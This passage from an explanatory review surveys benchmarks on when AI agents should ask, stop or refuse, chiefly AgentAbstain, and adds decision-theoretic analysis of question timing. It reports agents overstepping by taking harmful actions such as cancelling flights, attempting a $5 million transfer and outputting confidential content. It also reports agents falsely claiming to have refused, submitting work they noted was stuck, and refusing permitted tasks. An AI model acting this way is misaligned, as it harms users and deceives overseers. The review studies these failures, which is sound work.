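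How often a model asks also depends heavily on the set-up. With tasks from the same benchmark, Pu and colleagues had recorded questions in 87% of attempts by GPT-5.2, 79% by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 32% by Gemini 3 Flash. The models rank in the same order in both studies, but a finding such as "Gemini 3 Flash never asks" applies only to one set of instructions and tasks.

### Knowing when to stop

Sometimes an agent should stop because going ahead would be wrong or harmful. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) is a benchmark that tests this with 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should do one version of the task but refuse or ask for clarification on the other, which differs in a single detail. For example, a file's own records might label it as the 2024 draft while an official register gives 2025.

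An agent scores on a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. One that always acts or always refuses gets zero, and one that chooses at random can't average above 25%. The test is therefore harder than HumanAgencyBench to pass by responding the same way every time.

Among 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.5%, Claude Opus 4.7 59.4%, GPT-5.5 52.5% and GPT-4o 33.0%. On average, models correctly handled 81% of the tasks they should do but only 59% of those they should not do. They were best at recognising that they lacked a necessary tool (67% of pairs) and worst at handling conflicting evidence (28%).

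The failures differed greatly in how much harm they could do. In 17.8% of the runs where agents should have stopped, they avoided the harmful action but didn't tell the user why. In 19.7%, they took the action. In another 2.6%, they took it and then claimed to have refused. Several models cancelled a flight before noticing that the user's instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. Three tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

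On this benchmark, newer Claude and Gemini models were better at stopping than their predecessors, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting but worse at stopping. Developers therefore can't assume that a more capable model will also be better at stopping.

These figures will date quickly, as the jump in HumanAgencyBench scores during 2025 suggests. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in any of these six benchmarks, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and its successors. MemPABench included the later GPT-5.6 Sol and still found under-asking, which suggests that the problem persists in newer models.

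### Detecting a gap, valuing the answer and choosing the moment

An agent may fail to ask because it doesn't notice that it lacks information, because it misjudges what an answer is worth, or because it asks at the wrong time. The benchmarks contain evidence of all three.

Some models clearly have trouble detecting missing information. In HiL-Bench, the two GPT models resolved at most 27% of the gaps, and having someone to ask barely changed the kinds of mistake they made. Pu and colleagues found that a vague phrase such as "the file" could mislead agents more than removing the detail, because the agents confidently picked a file.

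Better detection alone would not fix some failures, because agents often carry on after a problem has become apparent. In AgentAbstain, some tasks revealed a problem only after the agent had started work. In 74% of the failures on those tasks, the agent had already received the information that should have stopped it. GPT-5.4, for instance, read out a label marking a document as confidential and then produced the protected content. Trinh and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway.

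Decision theory helps little with detection because it takes the probabilities as given. Suppose an agent is 98% sure that "value" means the first column, when the true probability is 50%. If the right column is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, the agent will value the user's answer at 0.02, when it is really worth 0.5. If asking reduces the payoff by 0.05, the agent will apply Horvitz's rule correctly and not ask. The agent needs better calibration, as LookOut's classifier did.

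In decision theory, a question about style has no value if any style would do, and an agent should be more cautious when the stakes are higher. Liu and colleagues found no sign of this extra caution in AgentAbstain. The models refused or asked in 63% of the tasks that could change something, such as by deleting a file, and in 62% of those that only required a report. The comparison is crude, since a wrong report can do more harm than a trivial change to a file. Still, it suggests that developers shouldn't rely on a model to consider the stakes unprompted. They could supply the stakes as explicit utilities, as Dong and colleagues did, but researchers have tried that method mainly in short exchanges, not in tasks with hundreds of steps.

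The evidence on timing is less consistent. Gulati and colleagues say LHAW had already identified timing as a problem, but the model that reviewed LHAW's questions found faults of timing or strategy in at most 4% of the attempts that included a question. It found unnecessary questions in up to 38% of those attempts, and badly constructed ones, usually several questions combined into one, in 45% to 97%. A reviewer may not notice that a reasonable question came too late, so the 4% could be an underestimate.

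Waiting to ask helps while an agent is still learning about the task, as in the example of the half-written reply about Thursday, but does harm once the agent starts to build on a guess. This explains how two findings that seem to conflict can both be true. On MCP-Atlas, an answer about the goal lost most of its value within the first third of the task, which favours asking at once. In HiL-Bench, an agent could find few of the gaps until it had explored. An agent should therefore read the files first, ask next and only then start building, which is the order Stoisser and colleagues imposed in Ambig-DS. The travel agent should likewise check that it can rebook before it cancels the flight.

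If the agent misses that moment, a question may no longer be worth asking. Suppose a finished task is worth $20 to the user and a question costs $3. If we treat the MCP-Atlas figures for goals as probabilities of success, an answer is worth $7.60 after 10% of the work but only $2 after 30%. An agent that first notices the missing information at 30% should therefore carry on and state its assumption in the result.
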